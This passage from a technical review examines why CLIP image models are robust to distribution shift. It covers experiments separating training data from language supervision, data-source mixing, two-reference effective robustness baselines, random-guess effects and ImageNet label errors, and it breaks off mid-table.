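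Crabbé and colleagues were mainly looking for a sign of robustness inside the networks that a user could check without shifted test images. They found that many robust models have a few "outlier features", which are numbers in the image embedding that are far larger than the rest. They measured this with kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when a few values are extreme. Kurtosis was 12.0 and 15.5 for the two zero-shot CoCa models and fell to 3.6 and 4.6 after fine-tuning on ImageNet. None of the models without effective robustness had outlier features. The team suggests that large, varied training sets produce both robustness and outlier features, so the features themselves may contribute nothing to robustness.

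*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) covers the largest collection, with 84 zero-shot CLIP models, 44 fine-tuned ones and 127 ImageNet models for comparison. Not all of the 84 are independent replications. The checkpoint list for an earlier version of the study, *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2023), includes several networks twice, saved after 31 and after 32 passes through the same data.

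Tu and colleagues studied robustness to ten separate factors using ImageNet-X, which labels how each ImageNet validation photograph differs from a typical picture of its class, for instance in pose or colour. For each factor, they plotted accuracy on the affected photographs against overall accuracy. CLIP models did better than the trend for ImageNet models on six factors: subcategory, texture, colour, shape, and objects that are unusually small or large. They did worse on pose and on objects only partly in view, and about the same on background.

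The count of six out of ten somewhat overstates CLIP's advantage. Pose, where CLIP is weak, applies to 16,080 photographs, while four of the six factors it wins on apply to fewer than 700 each, and "larger" applies to only 157. The weakness on pose is also surprising given CLIP's large lead on ObjectNet, but ObjectNet varies backgrounds as well as angles, so CLIP's score there may reflect several abilities.

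The plots also confirm the earlier comparison between OpenAI and LAION on a larger scale. For each factor, models trained on OpenAI's data fall on one line and models trained on LAION fall on another. The LAION models do better on unusual shapes, while the OpenAI models do better on pose and background. The LAION models share a line whether they were trained on 80 million, 400 million or 2 billion pairs, so the source of the data seems to matter more than the amount.

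Absolute scores vary between studies, even for the same network. For the LAION-400M ViT-B/32, Crabbé and colleagues report 60% on ImageNet, while Mayilvahanan and colleagues report 62.9%. Different prompt wording may explain the gap. A difference of two or three points between models therefore means little unless both scores come from the same study.

### How much of the gap remains

LAION's ViT-H/14, from 2022, loses 7.2 points on ImageNetV2, about three-fifths of the roughly 11.7 points that an ordinary classifier of the same accuracy would lose. BASIC, which has much higher ImageNet accuracy, still loses 5.1 points, compared with an expected 9.5. Zero-shot models have thus made the least relative progress on ImageNetV2, the mildest of the five shifts.

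On ImageNet-Sketch, ViT-H/14 loses 11.4 points and BASIC loses 9.6. Both drops are far smaller than the 51 points the ResNet-101 lost in OpenAI's original comparison, but larger than either model's drop on ImageNetV2.

The other three sets have fewer classes than ImageNet, so the same subtraction doesn't work for them. On ImageNet-R, ViT-H/14 scores 89.3%. A ResNet-50 scores 92.1% on normal photographs of the same 200 classes. If ViT-H/14 does about as well on those photographs, its gap is about 3 points. It still misclassifies 30% of the ObjectNet images and 41% of the ImageNet-A images.

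ImageNet-R is the closest to saturation. The three largest LAION-2B models score between 87.4% and 89.3% on it, and BASIC had already reached 95.7% in 2021, so little room remains to tell strong models apart. ImageNet-A still separates them widely, but not in order of ImageNet accuracy. OpenAI's best model from 2021 scores 77% on ImageNet-A and LAION's ViT-H/14 scores 59%, although ViT-H/14 is nearly 2 points better on ImageNet. OpenAI's model uses higher-resolution images, which may account for some of the difference. But the OpenAI and LAION versions of ViT-B/32, which have the same architecture and almost the same ImageNet score, also differ by 10 points on ImageNet-A. A high rank on this set therefore reflects the source of a model's training images as much as the model's quality.

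## Tracing the advantage to the training images, 2022 to 2026

CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in several ways at once, so OpenAI's comparison couldn't show which difference made it robust. In 2022 Alex Fang and colleagues tried to separate them in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They considered five possible causes:

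- the size of the training set
- the training distribution, meaning what kinds of images the set contains
- language in training, since CLIP learns from text instead of class labels
- language at test time, since CLIP's classifier comes from written prompts
- the contrastive loss, which rewards a model for picking out the matching text

Training set size was the easiest explanation to dismiss, because the subsampling experiments described earlier had not changed effective robustness. The effects of language supervision and the training distribution were harder to separate, because a team that switches from labels to web text usually changes the images too.

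### The same photographs with labels and with text

To test the effect of language alone, Fang and colleagues needed photographs that had both ImageNet labels and ordinary web text. ImageNet comes without text, but many of its photographs are from Flickr, and a 2011 release lists their web addresses. The team used these addresses to recover the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of the training images, and called the result ImageNet-Captions. The text is uneven. A picture of a drake is titled "Reflected Duck", and one of a rocking chair is titled "SILENT ROCKER", but the class name appears somewhere in the text for 94% of the images.

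They trained a ResNet-50 CLIP model on the images and text, and the same image encoder as an ordinary classifier on the images and labels. Labels teach ImageNet's classes much faster. With all the images, the classifier reached 48.7% on ImageNet and CLIP only 31.5%. A fair comparison therefore needs models with equal ImageNet accuracy, and the team's runs on smaller subsets include a pair that nearly match:

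| Test set | CLIP, 60% of the images (%) | Classifier, 20% of the images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 23.0 | 22.8 |
| ImageNetV2 | 17.6 | 18.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 8.0 | 8.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| ObjectNet | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Mean of the five shifted sets | 7.2 | 7.0 |

Learning from text made almost no difference to the average. CLIP has a small lead on ObjectNet, which also appears with the full dataset, but it is slightly behind on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Scores on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A are too low to differ much, so the rows for ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet are more informative.

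Changing the images, however, made a large difference. The CLIP model trained on all of ImageNet-Captions averages 10% accuracy on the five shifted sets. The YFCC-15M model in Crabbé and colleagues' comparison has about the same ImageNet accuracy but averages 18%.

Half a million captions may be too few to learn much about language, so Fang's team repeated the experiment with OpenAI's text encoder, already trained on 400 million image-text pairs, and a new image encoder. ImageNet accuracy rose from 31.5% to 35.6%, and to 38.3% when they kept the text encoder fixed, but effective robustness did not improve. A text encoder from a robust model apparently can't make an image encoder robust if the image encoder learns only from ImageNet's photographs.

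### Robustness without a language model

If the robustness comes from the images, a model trained on YFCC's images without learning language should also become robust. To test this, Fang and colleagues started with an image encoder trained on YFCC-15M with SimCLR, a contrastive method that uses no text and learns to give two altered copies of the same picture similar embeddings. They then turned the encoder into a classifier using labels from a simple text search. If an image's title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, they used that class as its label. They discarded all other images.

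The search labelled 1.7 million images, about 11% of the collection, but the classes varied widely in size. One class got 280,351 images, another got one, and 47 got none. Sampling the classes equally during training raised ImageNet accuracy from 15.0% to 32.1% in an early version of the method.

| Training on YFCC-15M (ViT-B/16) | ImageNet (%) | Mean of the shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 37.9 | 19.9 |
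| SimCLR, then classification | 35.7 | 18.8 |

The classifier is slightly less accurate than CLIP on both measures, but its effective robustness is similar. For both models, shifted accuracy is about 53% of ImageNet accuracy. The method still depends on language because its labels come from people's captions, but it uses only the class names in those captions.

Fang, Wortsman and colleagues, in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in CLIP*, a set of conference slides, arrange the main experiments in a grid. With the results filled in, it looks like this:

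| Training images | Learning from class labels | Learning from text |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | On the trend | On the trend |
| YFCC-15M | Above the trend | Above the trend |

Moving from one column to the other changes little, but moving from the top row to the bottom row produces effective robustness. This is strong evidence against the original interpretation that learning from language was a likely source of CLIP's robustness.

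In this account, the model's robustness comes from its diverse training images, but language still has an important indirect role because it makes those images usable. People had to check every ImageNet image against a fixed list of classes, which is slow and favours pictures that fit the list. Web images often come with text already, so a model that can learn from that text can train on hundreds of millions of varied pictures that nobody has labelled.

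One comparison seems to support this, but its use of linear probes weakens the evidence. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINO, which learns from images alone, on the same 10 million web images. With linear probes, CLIP scored 65.8% on ImageNet and 53.0% on ImageNetV2, and DINO scored 66.4% and 53.5%. However, the probes themselves learn from ImageNet's labels, and OpenAI's linear probe had lost nearly all of CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNetV2. By the trend line used earlier for that set, both new models are within about 0.2 points of the score expected for an ordinary classifier. The probes could therefore have removed any advantage that language gave to zero-shot CLIP. Language clearly helped with finer distinctions, as CLIP was 20.6 points better than DINO at telling car models apart and 9.3 points better on bird species.

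### Prompts and the contrastive loss

Fang and colleagues studied the effect of language at test time by changing the prompts of a trained CLIP model. In more than a hundred runs, they varied the class names, the number of synonyms and the templates, and surrounded the class names with random words. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by making the classifier worse.

This can happen because random guessing is equally bad on every test. Replacing half of zero-shot CLIP's answers with random guesses would lower its accuracy from 76.2% to about 38.2% on ImageNet and from 70.1% to about 35.1% on ImageNetV2. The trend predicts 28.2% on ImageNetV2 for a model with 38.2% accuracy on ImageNet, so effective robustness would rise from 5.9 to 6.9 points. The gains from unusual prompts were about what adding random guesses would produce, so the team ruled out prompts as the source of CLIP's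 robustness.

To test whether the contrastive loss explained CLIP's robustness, Fang and colleagues examined models pretrained on ImageNet with SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV, three methods that learn by comparing images with one another. These models had little or no effective robustness. A non-contrastive model, a masked autoencoder that learns by filling in hidden parts of a picture, had somewhat more, though far less than CLIP. Fang and colleagues couldn't explain this exception, but it suggests that the training method can matter a little even when the images stay the same.

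### What happens when sources are mixed

These experiments show that training on YFCC makes models more robust than training on ImageNet does, but not which property of YFCC is responsible. Fang and colleagues called it diversity. If diversity simply meant drawing on more kinds of web data, combining several collections should improve robustness.

Later in 2022, *Quality Not Quantity*, by Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, compared ResNet-50 CLIP models trained on six different sources: YFCC, LAION, CC12M, RedCaps (from Reddit), WIT (from Wikipedia) and the stock-photo site Shutterstock. No source was best on every shift. At a given ImageNet accuracy, Shutterstock did best on ImageNet-Sketch and RedCaps did best on ObjectNet, while LAION, CC12M and Shutterstock all did well on ImageNet-R, and all six sources gave nearly the same accuracy on ImageNetV2.

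The team then trained models on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION. The resulting trend line lay between those for 15 million pairs from either source alone. As the team varied the proportions, the line moved smoothly from one source's line to the other's. Using all 30 million pairs gave almost the same line as the equal mixture of 15 million, so the intermediate result wasn't due to having too little data from each source. Training on both sources diluted the better one's robustness instead of combining their strengths.

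Nguyen and colleagues explain this with a simple model of two-class problems. Each dataset has a direction in a high-dimensional space that separates its two classes. Let t be the direction for the training data, r for the reference test and s for the shifted test. Let q_r and q_s measure how clearly the classes stand out from the noise in each test. On the probit scale, the models trained on one source then lie on a line through the point for random guessing, with slope

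$$\frac{q_s \cos(s,t)}{q_r \cos(r,t)}.$$

Training set size affects both accuracies in the same way, so it cancels out. In this model, mixing two sources averages their directions, and the resulting slope always lies between the slopes of the two sources.

Suppose q_r and q_s are equal and the directions of the reference and shifted tests are 60 degrees apart. A source with the same direction as the reference test gives a slope of 0.5. A source halfway between the tests gives a slope of 1, meaning equal accuracy on both. An equal mixture of these sources is 15 degrees from the reference test and gives a slope of cos 45° / cos 15°, or about 0.73. A model with 84% accuracy on the reference test would score 69% on the shifted test if trained on the first source, 77% if trained on the mixture, and 84% if trained on the second source.

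Combining models had the same effect on robustness as combining their training data. When the team averaged the outputs of a YFCC model and a LAION model, the result fell on the line for models trained on an equal mixture of the two datasets. To predict how a new source will affect robustness, one can therefore train a model on it alone and average its outputs with those of an existing model, which takes less compute than training on the combined data.

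Most of these training sets had 15 million pairs or fewer, but later work found that LAION models trained on 80 million to 2 billion pairs share a line, which makes it more plausible that the results carry over to larger models. "Diversity" is too vague to explain these results. Robustness seems to depend on how much the training images help with a particular shift, and adding a less useful source can reduce it.

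### Evidence that captions matter directly

Other researchers have argued that language plays more than the indirect role Fang and colleagues gave it. *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) proves that, in some simple settings, learning from detailed captions makes a model more robust than learning from labels.

In one example, cows nearly always stand on grass in the training images. Grass looks much the same everywhere, while cows vary a lot, so a classifier that learns from labels relies on the grass. During training, CLIP must also match each cow image to its own caption rather than another cow's. If the captions describe the animals, the model has to learn how cows differ from one another.

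In the mathematical version, the class y is +1 or −1. An image has an animal feature a, which is y plus random variation with variance σ², and a background feature b, which is close to +1 or −1 and agrees with y in a share p of the training images. With linear encoders, the zero-shot score for class y is approximately

$$y\left[(1+\sigma^2)\,a + (2p-1)\,b\right].$$

If σ² is 1 and p is almost 1, the animal has a weight of 2 and the background a weight of 1. For a cow on the wrong background, the score averages 2 − 1 = 1 with a standard deviation of 2, so the model is right about 69% of the time. It is right about 93% of the time on the usual background, so its accuracy is 81% if both backgrounds are equally common. The best possible accuracy is below 85%. A classifier trained on labels is right at most two-thirds of the time overall and at most a third of the time on the wrong background.

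The benefit depends on the captions. If they mention a cow but nothing about how it looks, the σ² term disappears and the two weights become equal. Accuracy on the wrong background then falls to 50%, which is chance.

A second mechanism is learning about objects that appear in pictures of other classes. If the captions of some wolf pictures mention bare trees, the model can learn that trees needn't be green, while a classifier given only the label "wolf" isn't trained to recognize the trees.

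Xue and colleagues also tested captions on real images from two captioned datasets, MSCOCO and Conceptual Captions. CLIP training gave better robustness than training on labels, and replacing the captions with class labels removed some of the benefit. However, they trained only small networks on top of OpenAI's frozen CLIP encoders, which had already been trained on 400 million varied images and their text. The results therefore show that captions can help in a final stage of training, but offer little evidence about how the image features became robust. In a separate experiment, they trained whole models from scratch and found that robustness fell when they changed the loss so that the model no longer had to tell apart images and captions from the same class.

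The theory can be consistent with the ImageNet-Captions result. Under the theory, captions help when they describe the right details, and a title like "SILENT ROCKER" doesn't describe the chair. Ordinary web text may describe images too poorly for captions to have a large effect.

*What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) also found a benefit from more descriptive text, but it measured robustness by how strongly a model's accuracy on a class depends on how common that class is in the training data. Part of CLIP's advantage on this measure did not come from language. An ordinary classifier became much less biased toward common classes when each training step used only a random selection of the classes, much as a CLIP batch contains only some of the possible texts.

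### A closer comparison with supervised classifiers

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, compared CLIP with classifiers while controlling which styles of picture they trained on. They combined ImageNet-Captions with DomainNet, a dataset of 345 classes in six styles, and tested the models on 15 classes in one style at a time. The table shows accuracy when training included only photographs, and when it also included every non-photographic style except the one in the test:

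| Test style | CLIP, photographs (%) | Classifier, photographs (%) | CLIP, other styles added (%) | Classifier, other styles added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 20.3 | 17.6 | 27.4 | 30.8 |
| Infographics | 11.8 | 10.9 | 13.6 | 14.5 |
| Paintings | 34.1 | 32.6 | 33.8 | 35.7 |
| Quick doodles | 0.8 | 0.7 | 4.8 | 10.1 |
| Sketches | 19.5 | 15.0 | 30.1 | 27.4 |

Adding other styles to the training images raised CLIP's accuracy on sketches by 10.6 points and the classifier's by 12.4. CLIP and the classifier differed by 2.7 to 4.5 points, so the choice of images again mattered more than the choice between text and labels.

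Kempf and colleagues conclude from their effective-robustness plots that CLIP was consistently slightly more robust than the classifier, and suggest that richer captions may be the reason. In plain accuracy, CLIP leads on all five styles after training on photographs alone, but the classifier leads on four of the five once the other styles are added to the training data.

CLIP's lead was clearer, at about 3 to 7 points on clip art, paintings and sketches, when training included the test style but left out the 15 test classes in that style. If every sketch in training shows one of the other 330 classes, either kind of model may learn that a sketch is never of a banana. CLIP seems less affected by this, but caption richness is only a partial explanation at best. Only the ImageNet photographs had natural text. DomainNet has no captions, so the team wrote simple ones such as "a sketch of a banana",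 which add only the style to the label.

A small direct benefit from language is therefore plausible. But these tests use small models and DomainNet's own images, so they don't show how much of CLIP's lead on the ImageNet shifts that benefit could explain.

### Inside robust image encoders

To investigate what a robust model learns from its training images, Crabbé and colleagues looked for differences inside the image encoders, including the outlier features (unusually large numbers in the embedding) described earlier.

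They also counted the visual concepts that each encoder represents, using Broden, a collection of 63,305 images labelled with 1,197 concepts such as "street", "swirly" and "metal". They counted a concept if some direction in the embedding reliably separated images that contain it from images that don't. Zero-shot CLIP models represented more concepts than supervised classifiers. Two of the three CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions also represented many, though none of the three is robust. The third, whose text included Flickr tags as well as titles and descriptions, represented barely more than an ordinary ResNet-50. The number of concepts seems to depend on the text used in training. Training with language can evidently increase the number of concepts an encoder represents without making it more robust on these tests.

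Outlier features, which only robust models had, correlate more closely with robustness. When Crabbé and colleagues averaged the weights of zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP models in different proportions, as in WiSE-FT, the strength of the outliers rose and fell with effective robustness. But averaging changes the whole network, so this doesn't show that the outliers contribute to robustness.

There is also evidence that a model can be robust without outlier features. Fine-tuning on ImageNet removed these features, but most of the fine-tuned models kept a significant part of their effective robustness. Some robust zero-shot models also had no clear outliers. These results fit the team's suggestion that the features are a by-product of the training data and not a cause of robustness. Their presence is a reason to expect some robustness, but their absence is only weak evidence that a model lacks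 it.

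## Is ImageNet accuracy the right yardstick? 2023 to 2026

If CLIP's robustness comes from its training images, the usual way of measuring it may be unfair to ImageNet-trained models. Effective robustness uses a model's accuracy on ImageNet's validation set to predict its accuracy on other images. An ImageNet-trained ResNet learned from photographs similar to those in the validation set, but CLIP learned from a different collection. CLIP's ImageNet score may therefore understate its ability, and its predicted accuracy on the shifted sets would then be too low.

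Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) raised this objection in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* and showed that the choice of reference test can determine which models look robust.

### The same models against two reference tests

Shi and colleagues compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted set. When they plotted ImageNetV2 accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, the line for the YFCC models lay above the line for the ImageNet models, except at very low accuracies. This agrees with Fang and colleagues' earlier finding. Shi and colleagues then kept the same models and ImageNetV2 scores but replaced the ImageNet scores with scores on a test made from held-out YFCC pictures. In this second plot, the ImageNet models' line was mostly above the YFCC models' line.

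Each group looks robust when the reference test doesn't match its training data, because the mismatch lowers its reference accuracy and therefore its expected accuracy under the shift. ImageNetV2 is a deliberate copy of ImageNet, so ImageNet models should do better on it than their YFCC accuracy predicts, which makes the second plot less surprising. The same reasoning also weakens the first plot as evidence that CLIP is robust, because ImageNet models have an advantage on ImageNet's own validation photographs that carries over only partly to ImageNetV2. CLIP lacks that advantage, so its accuracy should drop less.

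The reversal also occurs without language supervision. Shi and colleagues tested ordinary ImageNet classifiers on CIFAR-10.2, another replication of CIFAR-10, after matching ImageNet's classes to CIFAR-10's ten. The ImageNet classifiers looked more robust than CIFAR-10 models when CIFAR-10 was the reference, but less robust when ImageNet was.

*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) attributes the linear trend in accuracy to the similarity between models. A passage written after CLIP's release suggests that CLIP can deviate from the trend because it differs from earlier models. Training on different data is an obvious way for a model to differ, and the CIFAR-10 result shows that this can be enough to move a model off the trend.

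### A baseline with two reference tests

Shi and colleagues' remedy is multi-ID effective robustness, where ID stands for "in-distribution", meaning similar to the training data. It uses one reference test for each training distribution in the comparison. Let x be a model's accuracy on the first reference test and y its accuracy on the second. The original formula fits a straight line on the logit scale, and the new one adds a term for the second test:

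$$\text{logit}(\text{expected shifted accuracy}) = w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b$$

Converting back from the logit scale gives the new baseline, and effective robustness is again the difference between actual and expected accuracy:

$$\beta(x,y) = \text{expit}\left(w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b\right)$$

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f), \text{acc}_2(f))$$

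The two weights and the offset come from an ordinary least-squares fit. In a three-dimensional plot on the logit scale, the baseline is a plane instead of a line.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ImageNet-trained model scores 70% on ImageNet and 50% on a test of web images, while a web-trained model scores 50% on ImageNet and 70% on the web images. Both score 60% under the shift. If ImageNet is the only reference, the web-trained model looks more robust because it matches the other model under the shift despite scoring 20 points lower on ImageNet. The ImageNet-trained model looks more robust if the web test is the only reference, for the same reason. If both weights are 0.5 and the offset is 0, the two-test baseline is 60.4% for each model, and neither has any effective robustness.

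YFCC and LAION have text but no class labels, so Shi and colleagues made their own labelled tests. They looked for class names in the tags of each YFCC image or the whole text of each LAION image, using the same kind of search as Fang and colleagues. For every class with at least 100 matching images, they moved 50 from the training data to the test set. This gave 22,550 YFCC images in 451 classes and 20,400 LAION images in 408 classes. Nobody checked the labels by hand. Each comparison used only the classes found in all its tests.

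Fitting a plane also requires models with many combinations of the two reference accuracies. Shi and colleagues trained such models on 5% to 50% of each dataset and on mixtures of ImageNet with YFCC or LAION in various proportions.

### CLIP's lead under the new baseline

The LAION comparison covers 107 models: 37 trained on ImageNet, 14 CLIP models trained on LAION pairs, and 56 trained on mixtures. It leaves out ImageNet-A, whose trend is nonlinear. The table shows how well each baseline fits all the models and the average effective robustness of the LAION models.

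| Shifted set | R², ImageNet only | R², both tests | LAION models, ImageNet only (points) | LAION models, both tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 1.42 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 0.982 | 9.48 | −0.65 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 | 8.71 | −1.10 |
| ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 | 4.24 | 1.77 |
| Average | – | – | 5.96 | 0.00 |

With both reference tests, the LAION models' average advantage disappears. The YFCC models' average fell from 2.59 to 0.77 points in the same way.

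The original gap is larger than 5.96 points. Taori and colleagues fitted their trend only to standard ImageNet models, but Shi and colleagues fitted theirs to all 107 models, and including the LAION models raised the line. The ImageNet models average 5.05 points below it, so the two groups differ by about 11 points. With both reference tests, the difference is close to zero.

Geometry partly explains the good fit. If each group of models lies along a line in the three-dimensional plot, and the two lines are parallel or cross, a single plane contains both. A plane could therefore fit both groups well even if one really were more robust, because the second reference score also indicates which data a model trained on.

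The models trained on mixtures are a better test because they don't have to lie on the plane through the other two groups. When Shi and colleagues left these models out of the fit, the plane still predicted their accuracy with an average error of 0.5 points on ImageNetV2, 1.6 on ImageNet-R, 2.6 on ImageNet-Sketch and 2.9 on ObjectNet. The plane therefore describes a real pattern, though only roughly on ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

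### Models from outside the fit

Shi and colleagues also applied the plane to downloaded OpenCLIP models, which were not used to fit it. These are ViT-B/32 models trained on LAION-400M, whereas the LAION models in the fit are ResNets trained on 15 million pairs. The table also includes models that the team trained on LAION and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, with and without WiSE-FT's weight averaging. Each cell gives effective robustness in points, first with ImageNet as the only reference, then with both tests as references.

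| Shifted set | OpenCLIP, zero-shot | Ordinary fine-tuning | WiSE-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 4.70 → 0.38 | −0.12 → 0.51 | 1.72 → 0.81 |
| ImageNet-R | 39.80 → 7.49 | −4.45 → 2.27 | 13.08 → 7.40 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 38.92 → −1.31 | 3.47 → 7.50 | 16.84 → 10.21 |
| ObjectNet | 6.94 → −1.35 | −4.07 → −2.26 | 1.52 → 0.31 |
| Average | 22.59 → 1.30 | −1.29 → 2.01 | 8.29 → 4.68 |

Effective robustness on ImageNet-R falls from 39.80 to 7.49 points, the largest absolute drop after ImageNet-Sketch. A ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M scores 73.5% on the full ImageNet-R. If its accuracy on Shi and colleagues' smaller set of classes is similar, the ImageNet-only line predicts about 34% and the plane predicts about 66%. Under the new measure, the model's accuracy on LAION-like images therefore accounts for about 32 of the 40 points, which no longer count as robustness.

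Neither figure for ImageNet-R is very reliable. The ImageNet-only line fit its own models poorly, with an average error of 9.2 points, so a distance of 39.80 points from it doesn't mean much. The remaining 7.49 points are several times the plane's usual error of 1.3 points. They could be real extra robustness, or the plane could be less accurate for models so much stronger than those used to fit it.

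The new measure also reverses the order of zero-shot and ordinarily fine-tuned models. With ImageNet as the only reference, the team's own LAION models average 6.0 points of effective robustness before fine-tuning, −1.3 after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.3 with WiSE-FT. With both tests as references, they average 0, 2.0 and 4.7 points, respectively. WiSE-FT ranks first on both measures and keeps more than half of its advantage under the new one, nearly all of it on renditions. Its lead on ImageNetV2 is under a point.

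Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from these results because it isn't clear what the training distribution of a weight-averaged model is. They are also cautious about SLIP, a variant of CLIP that also learns to match altered copies of the same image. On average, SLIP models trained on YFCC are 3.2 points above the plane, and ordinary CLIP models trained on YFCC are 1.3 points below it. The training method may therefore matter somewhat even when the images are the same, but the altered copies also change what the model trains on.

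### What a LAION reference test controls for

Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models have no greater effective robustness than standard classifiers. This conclusion depends on their stated assumption that ImageNet, YFCC and LAION images are more similar to one another than to the images in the shifted sets. If the LAION test set already contains sketches and cartoons, accuracy on it partly measures the same ability that ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch test.

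ImageNet contains few renditions because its instructions excluded them. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the whole validation set and marked only 410 of 31,448 single-label images (1.3%) as renditions. The LAION test has no such rule, so a drawing with the text "banana cartoon" can enter it as a banana.

In a hypothetical example, a fifth of the images in a web test are renditions. Two models each recognise 80% of the photographs, but the first recognises 80% of the renditions and the second 30%, so they score 80% and 70% overall. The baseline therefore predicts higher ImageNet-R accuracy for the first model, which may then show no effective robustness even though it is far better at recognising renditions.

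The results fit this worry. ImageNet accuracy alone predicts accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly but predicts accuracy on the two sets of renditions very poorly, and adding the LAION test helps most on those two sets. However, the LAION score would also improve the fit if it merely identified the models trained on LAION, so the pattern doesn't prove that renditions are responsible. A LAION test restricted to photographs would help separate these explanations. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) describes a classifier that could be used to build such a test, since it sorts LAION's images into natural pictures and renditions.

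Shi and colleagues' case is strongest on ImageNetV2, where OpenCLIP's advantage falls from 4.70 to 0.38 points. Renditions in the LAION test can't easily explain that drop, because the original instructions for ImageNetV2 also excluded drawings and paintings. But CLIP's advantage was smallest on ImageNetV2 to begin with.

The method also needs a reference test set drawn from each model's training distribution. OpenAI hasn't released CLIP's training data, so Shi and colleagues couldn't apply the method to the models behind the 2021 result. The ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M is a reasonable substitute, though its strengths on individual test sets differ from those of OpenAI's version.

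With ImageNet as the only reference, effective robustness is how much better a model does on other images than an ordinary ImageNet classifier with the same ImageNet score. This is useful to someone who has only ImageNet scores, and CLIP's lead by this measure is real. The two-test measure shows whether a model does better than expected from its accuracy on both kinds of training image. A score of zero means that CLIP does about as well under the shift as those accuracies predict, but an ImageNet classifier may still recognise fewer sketches.

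Shi and colleagues recommend the two-test measure mainly for comparing models with different training data. Among their LAION models alone, its robustness rankings on ImageNetV2 tended to be the reverse of those from a measure that used only the LAION test, with a rank correlation of −0.49.

Someone choosing a model for unfamiliar images may need only its accuracy under distribution shift, without a baseline. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that vision-language models took 14 of the top 15 places in a ranking by that measure. The best reached 87%, against 79% for the best self-supervised model with large-scale pretraining. The paper suggests that language probably contributes to this lead, but a ranking of finished models can't separate the effect of language from that of the training images, and the controlled experiments pointed mainly to the images.

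### How random guesses raise the score

Another weakness of effective robustness, whichever reference test is used, is that random guesses can raise it. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* showed this in its prompt experiments. The gain was only about a point in the earlier zero-shot CLIP example, but it is larger for an ordinary classifier.

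A classifier with 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet and 64.2% on ImageNetV2 is exactly on the ImageNetV2 trend. Replacing half its answers with random guesses lowers these scores to about 38.2% and 32.2%. The trend predicts 28.2% on ImageNetV2 for a model with 38.2% on ImageNet, so the half-random classifier has an effective robustness of about 4 points. The best network with extra training data in the 2020 survey had 2.1 points.

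Replacing some of a model's predictions with random guesses can raise its effective robustness because the baseline trend, a straight line on the logit scale, is a curve in ordinary percentages. On a hard shifted set, that curve lies below the straight line between random guessing and the original model. Adding guesses moves the model along the straight line, and so above the curve. A second reference test doesn't necessarily prevent this, since guessing lowers both reference scores together.

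Random guessing is an extreme case, but it is a useful check on weak models with positive effective robustness. In Crabbé and colleagues' comparison, the CLIP model trained on CC12M scored 36% on ImageNet and was about 14 points above the trend for the five-set average. If an ordinary ResNet-50 from the same comparison were mixed with enough random guesses to lower its accuracy to 36%, it would be about 3 points above the trend. The CC12M model's advantage is much too large to explain this way. The explanation is harder to rule out for the YFCC-15M model, which was 7 points above the trend, because a ResNet-50 mixed down to its accuracy would again be about 3 points above.

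*Beyond Accuracy* divides shifted accuracy by reference accuracy in its main comparison. This almost removes the effect, because random guesses reduce both accuracies in nearly the same proportion. But the ratio also partly rewards ordinary accuracy. Along the ImageNetV2 trend, it rises from 0.74 for a model with 38% accuracy on ImageNet to 0.84 for one with 76%.

### Errors in ImageNet's labels

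Some of ImageNet's validation labels are wrong, which could also make a zero-shot model's reference accuracy too low. A classifier trained on ImageNet can learn the dataset's labelling mistakes and gain accuracy by repeating them, while CLIP has much less opportunity to do so.

For example, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) used an expert's labels for 159 photographs from ImageNet's weasel, mink, polecat and black-footed ferret classes in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, a study of 625 classes. Only about a third of the "polecat" photographs show European polecats, and nearly all the "black-footed ferrets" are domestic ferrets. EVA-02, a network fine-tuned on ImageNet, scored 73.6% with the original labels, compared with 67.9% for SigLIP 2, a large zero-shot model. With the expert's labels, SigLIP 2 scored higher, at 91.8% to EVA-02's 80.5%.

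Volkov and colleagues extended the relabelling to all 50,000 validation photographs. They found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show no object from any ImageNet class. A third of the images show objects from more than one class. The table compares SigLIP models, close relatives of CLIP, with supervised models, and excludes images with no valid label. The last column covers images with a single correct label that differs from the original.

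| Model | Original labels (%) | New labels (%) | Gain (points) | Images with a changed single label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, zero-shot | 84.87 | 87.86 | 2.99 | 43.68 |
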